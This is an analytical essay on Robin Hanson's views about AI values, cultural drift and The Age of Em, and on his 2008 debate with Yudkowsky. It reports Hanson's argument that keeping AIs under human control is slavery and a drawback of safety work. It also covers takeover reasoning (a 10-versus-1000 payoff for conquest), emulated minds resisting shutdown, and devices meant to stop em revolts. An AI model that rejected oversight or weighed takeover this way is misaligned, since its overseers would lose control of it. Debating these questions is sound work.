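Hanson expects our distant descendants to have values we would dislike, whether or not anyone builds an AI, because he thinks values have changed this way throughout history. He therefore sees AIs with strange values as one more kind of descendant. Yet since 2024 he has warned repeatedly that changing values could bring down our civilisation. He fears changes that competition between cultures has not tested, and he thinks most recent changes in norms are of that kind.

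### Unaligned without AI

When people call an AI unaligned, they mean that its goals differ from what humans want. In a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that even without AI, "our default future was never going to be aligned". He made three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very plastic, so people with much the same brains can have very different ways of life.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at about the same pace as technology and the economy.
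- That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If culture changed fifty times faster than it does now, a decade would bring as much change as five centuries do at the present pace. Many people would therefore live to see a society run by minds that had foreign values and were more powerful than them.

Hanson's claim that values keep pace with technology is doubtful. His evidence comes from very long periods. In a conversation paraphrased by the game designer Frank Lantz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson said that farming replaced the values of foragers with respect for hierarchy and obedience, and that growing wealth has since brought back some forager attitudes, such as a taste for democracy and travel. But children still take about twenty years to grow up, and adults seldom change their basic values quickly. For values to change fifty times as fast would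 almost require new kinds of minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that he found it hard to imagine technology advancing without moving towards AI, so the future "without AI" is more a thought experiment than a forecast.

Hanson conceded three differences between this future and a foom. In a foom, people make their descendants with metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, though he doubted this mattered much. The change also happens much faster, which he considered implausible. Finally, a single AI would be less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of the humans it had overtaken. In the slower case, older people might hope to retire on their investments, although Hanson thought this far from certain.

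One reader noticed that the list leaves out the death of every human. In a postscript, Hanson had pointed out that anyone who fears AI much more than human descendants must think those descendants far less likely than AI to kill earlier generations, and he asked how sure they were. Most people would be fairly sure, because the young have seldom killed off their own parents, even though peoples have often slaughtered other peoples. Yudkowsky fears both the death of everyone alive and a future without anything of value, and Hanson's comparison is much stronger on the second.

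### Mind children

Hanson went further in an August 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, where he called AIs "literally our descendants". He took the title from a phrase used by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Hanson argued that natural selection gave people a fear of strange and powerful rivals, but that it also favours creatures that help their descendants, even descendants who differ greatly from them. Fighting descendants because they are strange is therefore an evolutionary mistake. To show that AIs count as descendants, he defined "genes" as whatever parts of us shape the behaviour of those who come after us. He wrote that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Companies want AIs that can live and work among people, so they are giving them human tendencies such as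 laughter, friendship, and respect for law and democracy. Those AIs will pass these tendencies on to the AIs they help to build.

Hanson compared limiting AI to forbidding people to leave Earth on the grounds that people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might even kill them. He argued that it may make sense to take a side once there are two rival populations, but that before anyone has left, the future people of space are as much our descendants as the future people of Earth.

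Several readers of Overcoming Bias rejected the idea that AIs are kin. One imagined animals that adopt infants at random from the whole population. These animals would raise more "descendants", but selection would not favour the habit, because it would not spread their genes. Another reader asked whether llamas would become our descendants if people engineered them to be superintelligent.

Hanson's definition partly answers both cases, since the adopted infants might learn their foster parents' ways, and a llama raised on human language and law would inherit a good deal. But it makes descent a matter of degree. An AI that inherits almost nothing from us is hardly a descendant, so the argument depends on how much of human culture AIs absorb into what they want. One reader asked whether Hanson would support these mind children only if they inherited traits like humour and love. The essay predicts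 that they will, but does not make this a condition.

### The charge of partiality

Hanson also had an explanation for why so many people disagree with him. In 2023 he was struck by a study in which the typical AI expert gave a 3.9 percent chance that AI would nearly or completely wipe out humanity by 2100, while the typical superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. He had heard that discussion narrowed the gap between the two groups on other dangers but not on AI. He then recorded more than a dozen conversations with people with a range of views and summed them up in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* on Overcoming Bias.

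Hanson concluded that some people "other" the AIs more, meaning that they feel more strongly that humans are "us" and AIs are "them". He noticed that people who worry about AI also tend to think that human values change slowly around a fixed core, and that goodwill is what keeps people from preying on one another. They also tend to see AIs as all alike, selfish, and able to combine against us. Hanson thought these beliefs go together because they all come from partiality, just as people who favour their own race or nation often hold many low opinions of outsiders.

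This pattern could also arise without any prior dislike. Someone who expects AI minds to be very unlike human ones has reason to fear them, to doubt that they feel anything and to demand more control over them. Hanson accepted that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it, which makes the pattern weak evidence of bias.

Hanson accepted some kinds of partiality. In Lantz's paraphrase of Hanson's conversation with Mowshowitz, he distinguished "fertile" factions from others. He argued that people who favour their family or region help to spread their own genes and ideas, so selection can produce that loyalty, but that favouring one's own generation over later ones, or Earth over space, spreads nothing. Hanson thought that loyalty to humans over AIs was also infertile, and that people had wrongly extended to AIs a feeling that evolved for rivalry between existing groups.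 Mowshowitz answered that the line between humans and AIs is a good stand-in for other things he cares about, and that he would also be upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expected AIs to.

Hanson acknowledged that he is on the autistic spectrum, which probably makes him less horrified by unusual ways of thinking, but said this does not make him wrong. A reader suggested that Hanson pictures AIs as beings with values unlike ours, while many of his opponents picture a process with no values at all, such as automated factories building self-driving cars after people are gone. If so, their reaction is closer to how most people feel about a spreading chemical than to prejudice against foreigners.

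### Do humans have a core?

The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned Hanson's first assumption. In Lantz's paraphrase, she said that customs change a great deal but core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. She enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy a different food, but she wants to keep eating food she enjoys. She suspected that human biology limits how much human values can change, and that an AI would have no such limit.

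Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also argued that people don't know which of their values are fundamental, such as whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. If so, they are poorly placed to judge whether an AI wants things for the right reasons.

Grace did not need a full account of her values to answer this, just as someone can know that a place is far outside a country without knowing exactly where the border is. She was sure that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger, with nobody experiencing anything, would lack whatever she cared about. Hanson suggested that if customers care whether AIs have experiences, companies will supply AIs that do. Grace doubted that buyers would give it much thought. Hanson also said that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness, which weakens his suggestion,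 because a buyer could not tell an AI that feels joy from one that imitates it. But he thought the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious might be to make it conscious.

Hanson's best argument in the conversation was about levels of abstraction. Someone may accept losing a favourite song as long as people still like hip hop, then losing hip hop as long as people like music, then losing music as long as people enjoy something complex that takes skill. Hanson said it bothered him that no principle determines where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Grace's answer implies that each person should stop where their own concern stops, but it gives people who stop at different levels no way to agree.

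Mowshowitz accepted that values had changed but thought that people from the past would approve of many of the changes once they had time to think. He would also have been mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson listed things that would keep offending ancient visitors, such as our neglect of their gods, our disrespect for elders and our habit of putting romance before duty to family. He said that arguments have done little to change values, because people mostly go along with the world around them.

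Mowshowitz then asked how bad the future would have to be before Hanson wished that nobody had built AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky had asked Hanson which changes in values he would refuse to accept, and Hanson had not named one. This time he answered that he would have to prefer a future in which humanity lived on for some number of years and then died out. He said he found such judgements very hard, and considered a universe of paperclips a cartoonish extreme that evolution would not produce. When pressed, he said vast uniformity in every direction would be pretty disappointing, because most of the universe already looks like that to him, and he hopes for something with many complex parts.

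This is a limit, but Yudkowsky would call it far too loose. In Soares's parable, galaxies are full of endlessly varied puppet shows with no audience. That future passes Hanson's test, but few people would want it.

### If the facts are granted

Carlsmith gave the fullest reply to the charge of partiality in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. He took Hanson's criticism seriously, but first addressed two misunderstandings. He wrote that people like Yudkowsky do not mind that AIs run on silicon, and are generally willing to care about AIs that can be happy. He also argued that fear of someone different is sometimes justified. For example, if Bob differs from you in liking to murder people, it is reasonable to worry when he gains power.

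As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument, some people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people and seize their property, and more likely to have values that lead to a worthless future. Hanson thinks neither belief is true, and if he is right, the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism.

One defense of the middle step is that AIs will be like us, because companies will design them to fit into human jobs and laws will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thought Hanson had not argued this well enough. An AI can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and laws may not protect people if AIs hold most of the power. One commenter defended Hanson by pointing out that AIs need not unite. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a team, and each additional AI that hears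 of a plot might expose it. Another commenter agreed that takeover is less likely if many of the AIs are reliably on our side, but thought that otherwise humans could fare much the same whether or not the AIs unite.

The other way is to argue that future humans will be unlike us. Carlsmith found this more interesting, though he suspected that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us if they had time to reflect. Carlsmith then assumed for the sake of argument that Hanson was right about the facts, and that even without AI, human values would drift until the world our descendants made was worthless from our point of view. Someone who wants the future to be good would naturally conclude that people need more control over the values of future humans too, rather than that they should tolerate the drift.

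Hanson's usual answer is that we are glad our ancestors did not stop us from becoming what we are. Carlsmith thought this was a poor test, because nearly any creature, even one that wanted as much suffering as possible, would be glad that nobody prevented its values. He preferred to ask whether the ancient Greeks themselves would be glad of what we became, if they understood everything. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

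But Hanson can't accept this comforting story, because he says reason had little to do with the change. On his account, the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, and we should expect to be equally horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith asked why that would be good.

He did not conclude that people should fix the values of later generations, because he wanted to leave room for moral progress and remained uneasy about anyone having that much control. He also rejected Hanson's comparison of such influence to brainwashing. He argued that choosing which of two possible people will exist does not brainwash the other, but admitted that the worry is more serious for AI training, which reshapes a system that already exists.

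Carlsmith's reply shows that Hanson's forecast cannot justify tolerance without some further reason. In the conversation with Grace, Hanson gave two, saying it was neither feasible nor fair to try to reduce the risk that descendants will forget what we care about. If control is impossible, it makes little sense to demand it, but its impossibility would not make the outcome any better. Hanson supported the moral claim about fairness by comparing our descendants to children, whom parents raise to be like themselves but also allow to choose what they become.

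### The alarm about cultural drift

In 2023 Hanson's main fear was that people would stop change altogether. He thought that if people had understood earlier changes in advance, they would have voted against most of them, as he believes they did with nuclear power. He told Grace that a frightened humanity might coordinate to keep its descendants from changing, stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He preferred a future in which strange descendants filled millions of galaxies.

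Much of Hanson's writing soon turned to a different worry, cultural drift. His index of posts on Overcoming Bias, *My Culture Posts*, lists two from 2018, three from late 2023 and more than forty from 2024. His main essay on the subject, "Beware Cultural Drift", appeared on 11 April 2024.

Cultural drift, in Hanson's sense, is change in shared norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive. The idea comes from biology. Some features of a species, such as how its members find mates, work only if the whole species shares them, so they improve mainly when some species outlast others. Hanson thinks norms and marks of status are similar. A person can try a new song or gadget alone, but not a new rule about marriage or respect, so norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones disappear.

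This process needs many different cultures, strong pressure on each, and slow change within them. Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that the world has much less of all three than it did a few centuries ago. Trade and travel have merged many cultures into something close to one, famine and war destroy fewer societies, and norms change faster within each society, so nothing removes the harmful changes.

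Hanson thinks falling birth rates are one result. In August 2024 he predicted on Overcoming Bias that world population will begin to fall in a few decades and that innovation will then stall for a long time. He also predicted that in a few centuries small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, will replace today's dominant culture. He says these groups have long doubled every twenty years, a rate that produces about a thousandfold growth in two centuries.

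The tone of these posts is quite unlike that of his writing on AI. In "Betrayed By Culture" (October 2024, quoted in Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*), Hanson wrote that he had loved his culture deeply, now saw it as broken, and could not stay loyal to it. In "Fear Change", posted on Overcoming Bias in January 2025, he warned that activists have been changing values for centuries without anyone checking the long-term effects. He wrote that change is good when people vet each step enough to know that it makes them better, and ended with "Beware value change." He has also blamed people's trust in activists who seem sincere and have prestige, and predicted on Overcoming Bias that our civilisation will probably fall to drift.

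Some readers of Overcoming Bias have doubted that the danger is so great. One distinguished inborn ultimate values, such as warmth and freedom from pain, from the many local values that help satisfy them, and argued that people can often work out a local value again after their culture loses it. This resembles Grace's point about a human core. If it is right, human values cannot drift as far as Hanson fears, or as far as his case for tolerance assumes. Another reader said the problem corrects itself, since on Hanson's own account the Amish would replace the lost population.

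### AI as the cure

Hanson came to see digital minds as the most likely solution to harmful cultural drift. If companies may copy ems or AIs whenever it is profitable, there will soon be so many that their wages fall to what it costs to keep them running. Cultures of digital minds with bad norms could then fail, as human cultures once did through poverty and war. He also expected some variety among these cultures, because different groups would manage the change to digital life differently. He thought their norms would probably drift as ours do, but under much stronger selection.

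In August 2024 Hanson thought that people probably would not develop human-level AI in the roughly seventy years' worth of innovation he believed remained. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic. If human-level AI arrives long before the population falls, his main remaining worry is whether people will let AIs develop their own cultures.

Hanson fears that people will force AIs to keep today's human values, in which case the AIs will drift along with humans and fail to cure cultural drift. He calls such control a form of slavery and considers this a neglected drawback of work on AI safety. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will not love AIs enough to protect them from competition or hate them enough to keep them under control.

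One of his readers used the argument against foom. An AI that cannot be sure its improved successors will share its goals faces the same problem of drift that people do, so it has a reason not to build them. Anyone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore expect a clever AI to hesitate before improving itself.

### Does the alarm contradict the tolerance?

Hanson still holds both positions. He published "Don't Other AIs" on 25 September 2026 and "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift" four days later. The positions are easier to reconcile if he judges values by whether they help a culture last and grow, not by whether they resemble ours.

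| Possible future | Do its values resemble ours? | Does competition test them? | Hanson's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ems or AIs evolve freely in a market | Less and less | Yes | Welcomes it |
| People hold AIs to current human values | Yes | No | Opposes it |
| Today's world culture goes on drifting | At first | Hardly | Fears it |
| The Amish or similar groups take over | Partly | Yes | Regrets it |

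Adaptiveness explains the first three rows, but not the fourth. When one culture dies out and a more fertile one replaces it, selection is working as Hanson says it should. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, written by someone who had watched his talk at the 2024 Manifest conference, makes this point. Hanson asked the audience to look at culture from outside, but the losses he described, such as centuries without innovation and a less liberal world, matter most to people inside our culture.

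In a reply, someone who appears to be Hanson accepted this. The writer said that we value things about our culture that would disappear if a very different one replaced it, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement by a Christian one. The writer added that the outside view is meant to show people that their culture is in danger.

That reasoning is very close to Yudkowsky's. If Romans had good reason to resist Christians, people today have at least as good a reason to resist AIs whose values are much further from theirs. Hanson could answer that the Amish would bring centuries of stagnation while AIs would keep civilisation growing, and that he expects AIs to inherit markets, law and free inquiry from us. The first answer implies that growth is what he values. In the second, he would be judging descendants partly by their likeness to us, as Yudkowsky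 does, but with a more hopeful forecast.

In 2023 Hanson defended change partly by arguing that our ancestors failed to prevent it and we are here as a result. By 2025 he thought that norms had been drifting in a harmful direction for centuries (two or three, according to a reply that seems to be his). If so, the changes most people would cite as progress, including many in the treatment of women and minorities, are not evidence that change usually turns out well. Hanson may still defend earlier changes, because he thinks selection was stronger then.

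Some readers questioned whether adaptiveness deserves such weight. Hanson wrote that people are not their values and should be willing to consider that those values are broken. One commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that nobody can criticise a value except by appealing to another, and a second wrote, "I am also not evolution's values."

Another reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson has called it inexplicable that people expect freely evolving digital minds to exterminate humans soon. He thinks law and competition, more than goodwill, already keep the peace among people and powerful organisations, and would do the same among AIs.

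## What do emulated minds value in The Age of Em, and how have readers judged that world?

The ems in Hanson's 2016 book love their work, trust other copies of themselves more than anyone else, and do not much mind ending after a few hours if another copy goes on. In most other ways they are like people. Hanson thinks most of them would be glad to exist. Scott Alexander accepted that they might be happy but doubted that this makes their world a good one. Bryan Caplan doubted that ems would be conscious, and thought their lives would be hard if they were.

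### How copying makes ems poor

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumed that people would learn to run scanned brains as software, which he called "ems", before anyone built human-level AI in another way. AI has since advanced faster than brain emulation, but the book is still Hanson's fullest account of what competition would do to human minds. He used standard results from economics, physics and psychology to work out how ems would live.

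Employers today pay excellent programmers well because there are few of them. With ems, a company that wanted a thousand programmers could copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. Whenever the pay for a job exceeds the cost of running another copy, somebody can profit by making one, and the extra workers push the pay down. Hanson expected wages to end up near subsistence, which for an em means the cost of computer hardware, energy and cooling. He estimated that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of running an em by the time ems made from a thousand people were competing for jobs and engineers had found a thousand useful small changes, or "tweaks", to their minds.

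Ems who are poor in this sense don't go hungry or get ill. Most live and work in virtual reality, where comfort costs almost nothing. But an em uses hardware even when it relaxes, so it can afford little leisure.

An employer who can have any number of copies of the best candidate has little reason to hire anyone else. Hanson therefore expected most ems to be copies of about a thousand people, as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. He later told The Jim Rutt Show that the number would be a few hundred, out of perhaps ten billion people available.

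The em economy also grows fast, doubling every month by Hanson's estimate. Today's economy takes about fifteen years to double, partly because people take so long to produce more people, whereas factories could make hardware for ems as quickly as they make other machines. Hanson based his estimate partly on how long factories now need to make machines equivalent to those they contain, and partly on the assumption that the next jump in growth would match the earlier ones. The typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, so a month feels to it like 83 years, and its economy seems to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

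Caplan, in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, called this growth forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He thought zoning rules, scarce resources and jobs that ems did badly would slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answered that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of the next one. But Hanson's forecasts about values depend mainly on low wages, which require only cheap copying. If the economy doubled every five years, ems could still be poor, and employers would still choose which minds to copy.

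### A copy for one day's work

Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires, and he expected most ems alive at any moment to be spurs. He estimated that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the worker loses the chance to learn from the task.

In an example with invented prices, an em accountant costs one dollar to run for each hour she experiences. She works twelve hours a day, as Hanson thought likely, and spends the other twelve sleeping and relaxing, so each day's work costs 24 dollars. A client offers her an extra audit that would take one working day. Doing it herself would mean running for an extra day, at a cost of 24 dollars. She could instead copy herself just after waking, and the copy could work for twelve hours and end before it needed to rest, at a cost of 12 dollars. If she normally worked eight hours a day, an eight-hour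 copy would cost a third as much as a full day.

If she sends the copy, she will not remember the audit or get better at her job from it. Suppose she has 10,000 working days left, each producing work worth 24 dollars. Doing the audit herself is worth the extra 12 dollars only if it makes her at least 0.005 percent more productive for the rest of her career. An experienced accountant who improves by 1 percent a year gains about half that much in a day, so she should send the copy. A trainee who improves by 10 percent a year gains about five times that much, so she should do the audit herself. Hanson expected most ems to be near their age of peak productivity, when they have little left to learn from a routine task.

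The accountant also has to decide how she feels about the copy's end. Hanson wrote that ems would ask whether they wanted to remember the task, not whether they should die. An accountant who regarded it as death and refused to make the copy would have to charge 24 dollars for an audit that her competitors could sell for little more than 12. She would lose the client, and nobody would pay for more copies of her. Ems in general could therefore come to accept short lives even if no individual em changed its mind about death. The copy could instead retire at a thousandth of its working speed for about 2.4 cents a day, because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed.

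### The argument over ems in 2008

Hanson had sketched much of this world in "Emulations Go Foom", his November 2008 post about rival teams racing to sell ems. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Each group would look for cheaper ways to run its ems while checking that they stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that an economist should at least mention when a company's plan "involves torture and murder". Hanson did not think it obviously unethical to experiment on an em that had volunteered, and said he had not been trying to make ethical claims.

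Shulman then imagined millions of copies of one worker, all called Alice, whom Google was about to shut down because their training was out of date. He asked whether they would accept this without resisting. In "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", Hanson answered that ordinary people in poor cultures had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of old people who could no longer work. In his view, we object to such things because we are rich enough to do so.

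Besides relying on culture, Hanson suggested that owners could prevent revolts by fitting ems with a device that would disable them, choosing ems that had never rebelled even in simulations, or letting other copies of the same em shut it down. By 2016 he relied more on ems being willing, since employers would copy people who were comfortable making spurs.

In the comments on the 2008 post, Hanson also gave a short version of his later case for the em world. He wrote that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life, if they could take part in the bargain. Shulman replied that people who do not exist yet cannot take part in bargains.

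### Clans and the values of farmers

Hanson thought competition would shape ems' personalities and habits as well as their attitudes to death. Productive people today tend to be conscientious, calm, married and religious, so he expected ems to be like this too. He also expected them to be workaholics, because employers would have little use for copies of people who weren't.

Hanson gave another reason to expect ems to be conservative in the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters. He thought that farming societies had moved people away from forager values through religion and strong pressure to conform, and that this pressure weakened as people grew rich and had less to fear. Ems would be poor again, so he expected them to care more than we do about honour, order, hierarchy and religion, and less about travel, leisure and variety. He expected their attitudes to sex, however, to stay closer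 to those of foragers.

Caplan objected that there is almost no correlation between income and conservatism. Hanson replied that he had cited studies of differences between rich and poor countries, and had explained what he meant by conservatism. Another problem with the argument is that a poor farmer might starve, while a poor em never feels hunger and lives in a beautiful virtual city. Ems mainly have to fear losing their work, and nobody knows whether that would make people as obedient and religious as the threat of famine did.

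Ems would also be loyal to a new kind of group, the clan, made up of all the copies of one original person. Hanson expected clans to invest their members' money, take legal responsibility for their actions and advise them based on the lives of millions of similar copies. He thought ems would trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. In 2008 he had been more doubtful about loyalty among copies. When Shulman suggested that copies of a few people could form a cartel and seize power, Hanson asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. By the time of the book he expected much more loyalty among copies, but he had not adopted Shulman's conclusion, since the book's clans still compete and form shifting political coalitions.

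### Would it be good to be an em?

Hanson wrote that he would mainly try to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be", and asked readers to see the ems' world from the ems' point of view before disowning them. But he also argued that the em world does well if we count how many creatures find their lives worth living, since there would be billions or even trillions of ems and productive people tend to be happier. Ems would also remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for.

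In his reply on Bet On It, Caplan complained that Hanson kept portraying the em world favourably, but that whenever someone found his arguments unconvincing, he said he was only describing it.

The ems' own opinion of their lives is weak evidence that their world is good by our standards. If employers copy only people who enjoy this kind of life, ems will report that they enjoy it, whatever other people would think of it. Their happiness may be real, and a utilitarian would count it, but it does not show that the em world suits human values in general.

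Alexander recommended the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) and thought it deserved a wide readership. He agreed that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day, but pointed out that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment. He gave Hanson credit for describing a future that would upset even people who claim not to worry about changing values, but was less sure that Hanson deserved credit for not being upset himself. He wondered whether people could admit that their values were "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them whatever the consequences.

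He was also suspicious of the leisure that ems would remember. An employer could let one em spend every day on holiday, then copy it each morning and set the copies to work. Every copy would remember a life of constant holidays but experience only a day of work.

Alexander's main fear was of tweaks to em minds. Drugs can already sharpen attention and suppress sexual desire, and software minds would have no bodies to suffer the side effects. He expected ems to lose their sex drive "about ten minutes" after the em era began. An employer might then control the part of an em's mind that produces pleasure, creating workers who never thought, or wanted to think, about anything except their current task.

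In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities, and love helps people maintain relationships. He added that Alexander wrote long essays while working full-time in a demanding job as a psychiatrist, so an em economy would want many copies of him much as he was. Hanson accepted that it was reasonable to worry about what people would lose, and offered no long-term assurances.

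This is a good reply about the first ems, but it applies to love and daydreaming only while nothing else does their job better. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a company would have no reason to keep its existing ems if a modified one did the same work with 10 percent less processing power. The inventors of such a change could earn a share of a whole industry's wages, so many people would look for one. Copying makes this pressure much stronger than among people, because one successful change can spread to an entire workforce at once.

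Caplan thought employers would choose to copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He therefore expected most of Hanson's detailed forecasts to be wrong. Hanson answered that workers have varied a great deal without becoming hard to understand. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and we still understand their lives by comparing them with our own.

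Caplan also asked why the owners of ems would not use the threat of pain. Hanson thought that pain motivates people only in the most routine physical work, and that torture does not get the best out of the world's most productive people. Caplan replied that research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and built a bomb quickly under threat of death. One example cannot show that fear made them productive. But Caplan was right that much depends on whether an em can leave, which is more a matter of law and ownership than of the em's values.

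### A rich world with nobody in it

Bostrom had described a worse possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He worried that competing minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until society was rich and technologically advanced but nobody in it was conscious.

Alexander had a similar worry, based on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and finally its chief executive with software. If its lenders and customers are also companies run by software, the whole economy can keep growing without serving any person's wishes. Alexander regarded the em world as an early stage of this process, and saw "almost no interesting difference" between an economy run by software and one run by fully tweaked ems.

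Hanson's reply took Alexander to be saying that people who concentrate on their work have no moral value. That reply may be fair to Alexander, who doubted that a mind that thought only about its task would have much consciousness, but it does not answer Bostrom, who asked whether efficient thinking has to be conscious at all. Hanson's points about breaks and daydreams suggest that minds like ours work better when they keep human habits, but not that conscious minds work better than other kinds.

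Caplan thought ems might not be conscious at all. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he asked why "mere simulations" would be. He also complained that Hanson claimed to avoid the philosophy of mind but in effect assumed that ems are people, by writing almost entirely about them rather than about biological humans. Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans in the em era, so a book that gave them equal space would be very short.

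Hanson's practical reason for the emphasis is sound, since a forecaster can predict what ems will build without knowing whether they feel anything. But his claim that their lives are worth living would be false if Caplan were right that simulations feel nothing. Only the biological humans would then count, and Caplan thought Hanson's forecast for them was very bright, though he doubted that it followed from the rest of the scenario.

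### How far would ems drift?

Ems begin with whole human minds, so nobody has to work out how to get human values into a machine, the problem that worried Yudkowsky most. If their values changed, it would be because competition favoured some ems over others, or because poverty and copying led them to live differently.

The early em world also does fairly well by the standards Yudkowsky set out in "Value is Fragile". If ems are conscious, they have real friends and do real work, and they still want some variety, although less than we do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that ems belong to the "modified-human family", not the AI family. His ethical complaint at the time was about how companies would treat them.

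Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) called The Age of Em the most serious attempt to describe a possible future in detail, and observed that most people today would not endorse many features of that future. But nobody chose the results of farming either, including slavery and stricter social hierarchies. He thought that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong, and that this could be true even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. One commenter replied that the values of ems did not seem very different, on an absolute scale, from ours or from those of people 150,000 years ago.

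Garfinkel also disagreed with an argument, apparently Hanson's, that value drift is no special reason to worry about AI, since human cultures can already vary so widely. Like Katja Grace, he thought that human biology strongly favours certain values and that AIs need not share that bias. If he is right, ems' values would change much less than those of AIs that did not start as copies of people, so a reader who finds the em world tolerable need not feel the same about a world run by other kinds of AI.

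Tweaks could weaken this biological bias even in ems. Hanson thought brains are too complicated for ems to lose any major human capacity completely, though they might become less interested in art, sex or parenting. But his forecast covers only the first year or two of the em era. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) called the book too conservative to deal with later periods in which stranger minds might dominate, and Hanson told Caplan he could say little about what would follow the em era.

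## Did they want different things from a single world power and from open competition?

To some extent they did. Yudkowsky wanted an authority, or at least a set of rules, that could bind everyone, and he wanted this even if AI improved too slowly for one machine to take over. Hanson objected mainly because setting up such an authority might require a fight. He did not argue in 2008 that open competition would turn out well, and Yudkowsky took his bleakest picture of it from Hanson's papers.

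### How fear of a winner can start a war

Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008, answered two scenarios. In Yudkowsky's, a state wins because it runs emulated researchers a day before its rivals. In Shulman's, an American or Chinese president who understands what emulations can do nationalises the leading company.

Hanson replied that people can describe any new technology as a war, because some gain more from it than others. In a total war, each side believes that the other will settle for nothing less than complete victory, so it stops cooperating, tolerates little dissent at home and devotes everything to winning. Because one side's belief forces the other to behave the same way, he concluded that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it.

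He thought large changes such as ems would be especially tempting to see this way, because they give hope to groups behind and frighten those ahead. If scanning worked well before computers were cheap, ems would replace workers gradually. If a group found the last missing piece when computers were already cheap, it could become enormously rich. Even then it might just enjoy its profits, since most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of peace and property rights, where winners rarely do others much harm.

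Yudkowsky had planned to call such cases "winner take all", and thought the phrase "total tech war" might itself spark violence. Hanson answered that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or lets you starve. They kept arguing in the comments, where Yudkowsky described three possible technology landscapes.

| Landscape | If rivals keep their discoveries secret | If rivals share them | Yudkowsky's example |
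|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates | None given |
| Steep | One rival pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates | Probably nanotechnology |
| Cliffs | One rival can take over | One rival can still take over | AI |

Yudkowsky thought that fear could be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape, where rivals can prevent a single winner by sharing but may be too suspicious to do so. On a cliff, he thought, even honest sharing fails, because someone eventually makes one more discovery and can use it to take over.

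Yudkowsky was wrong to limit the danger to steep landscapes, because a government that believed a rival's AI was about to take over the world might bomb the rival's computers even if the belief were false. But Hanson's argument does not show that AI has no cliffs, and he said he was still waiting for Yudkowsky's evidence that it does. The close race among AI laboratories since then is evidence against a cliff so far, though Yudkowsky placed the cliff at the point where an AI can improve itself.

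### Ten for trade, a thousand for conquest

Yudkowsky then asked what an unfriendly AI would do if it alone had nanotechnology. He supposed it would get 10 units of whatever it wants by sharing its technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe, and considered the choice obvious. The numbers are only illustrative. With them, if a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 percent.

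Hanson accepted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight. He complained that Yudkowsky had still not defined "unfriendly".

In "Singletons Rule OK", posted the next day, Yudkowsky distinguished having the option to take over from what someone does with that option. He called a technology winner-take-all if it tends to give somebody the option of becoming a singleton. Bostrom's 2006 paper "What is a Singleton?" defines the term without specifying whether the single decision-maker is kind or cruel. Yudkowsky thought some possible minds could hold this position without killing people or telling them how to live.

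Hanson agreed it was "not obvious that we would not want a singleton", provided people could choose what sort they got, but he was wary of the total war that might be needed to create one. He also worried about announcing such a plan, and compared it to a man who declares that he will squash an ant and badly underestimates what the ant can do in return. Even if no AI can easily take over the world, projects that say theirs will could provoke a serious conflict. Yudkowsky answered that he had not attacked anyone, and that he cooperated with the rest of the world every time he went to the supermarket.

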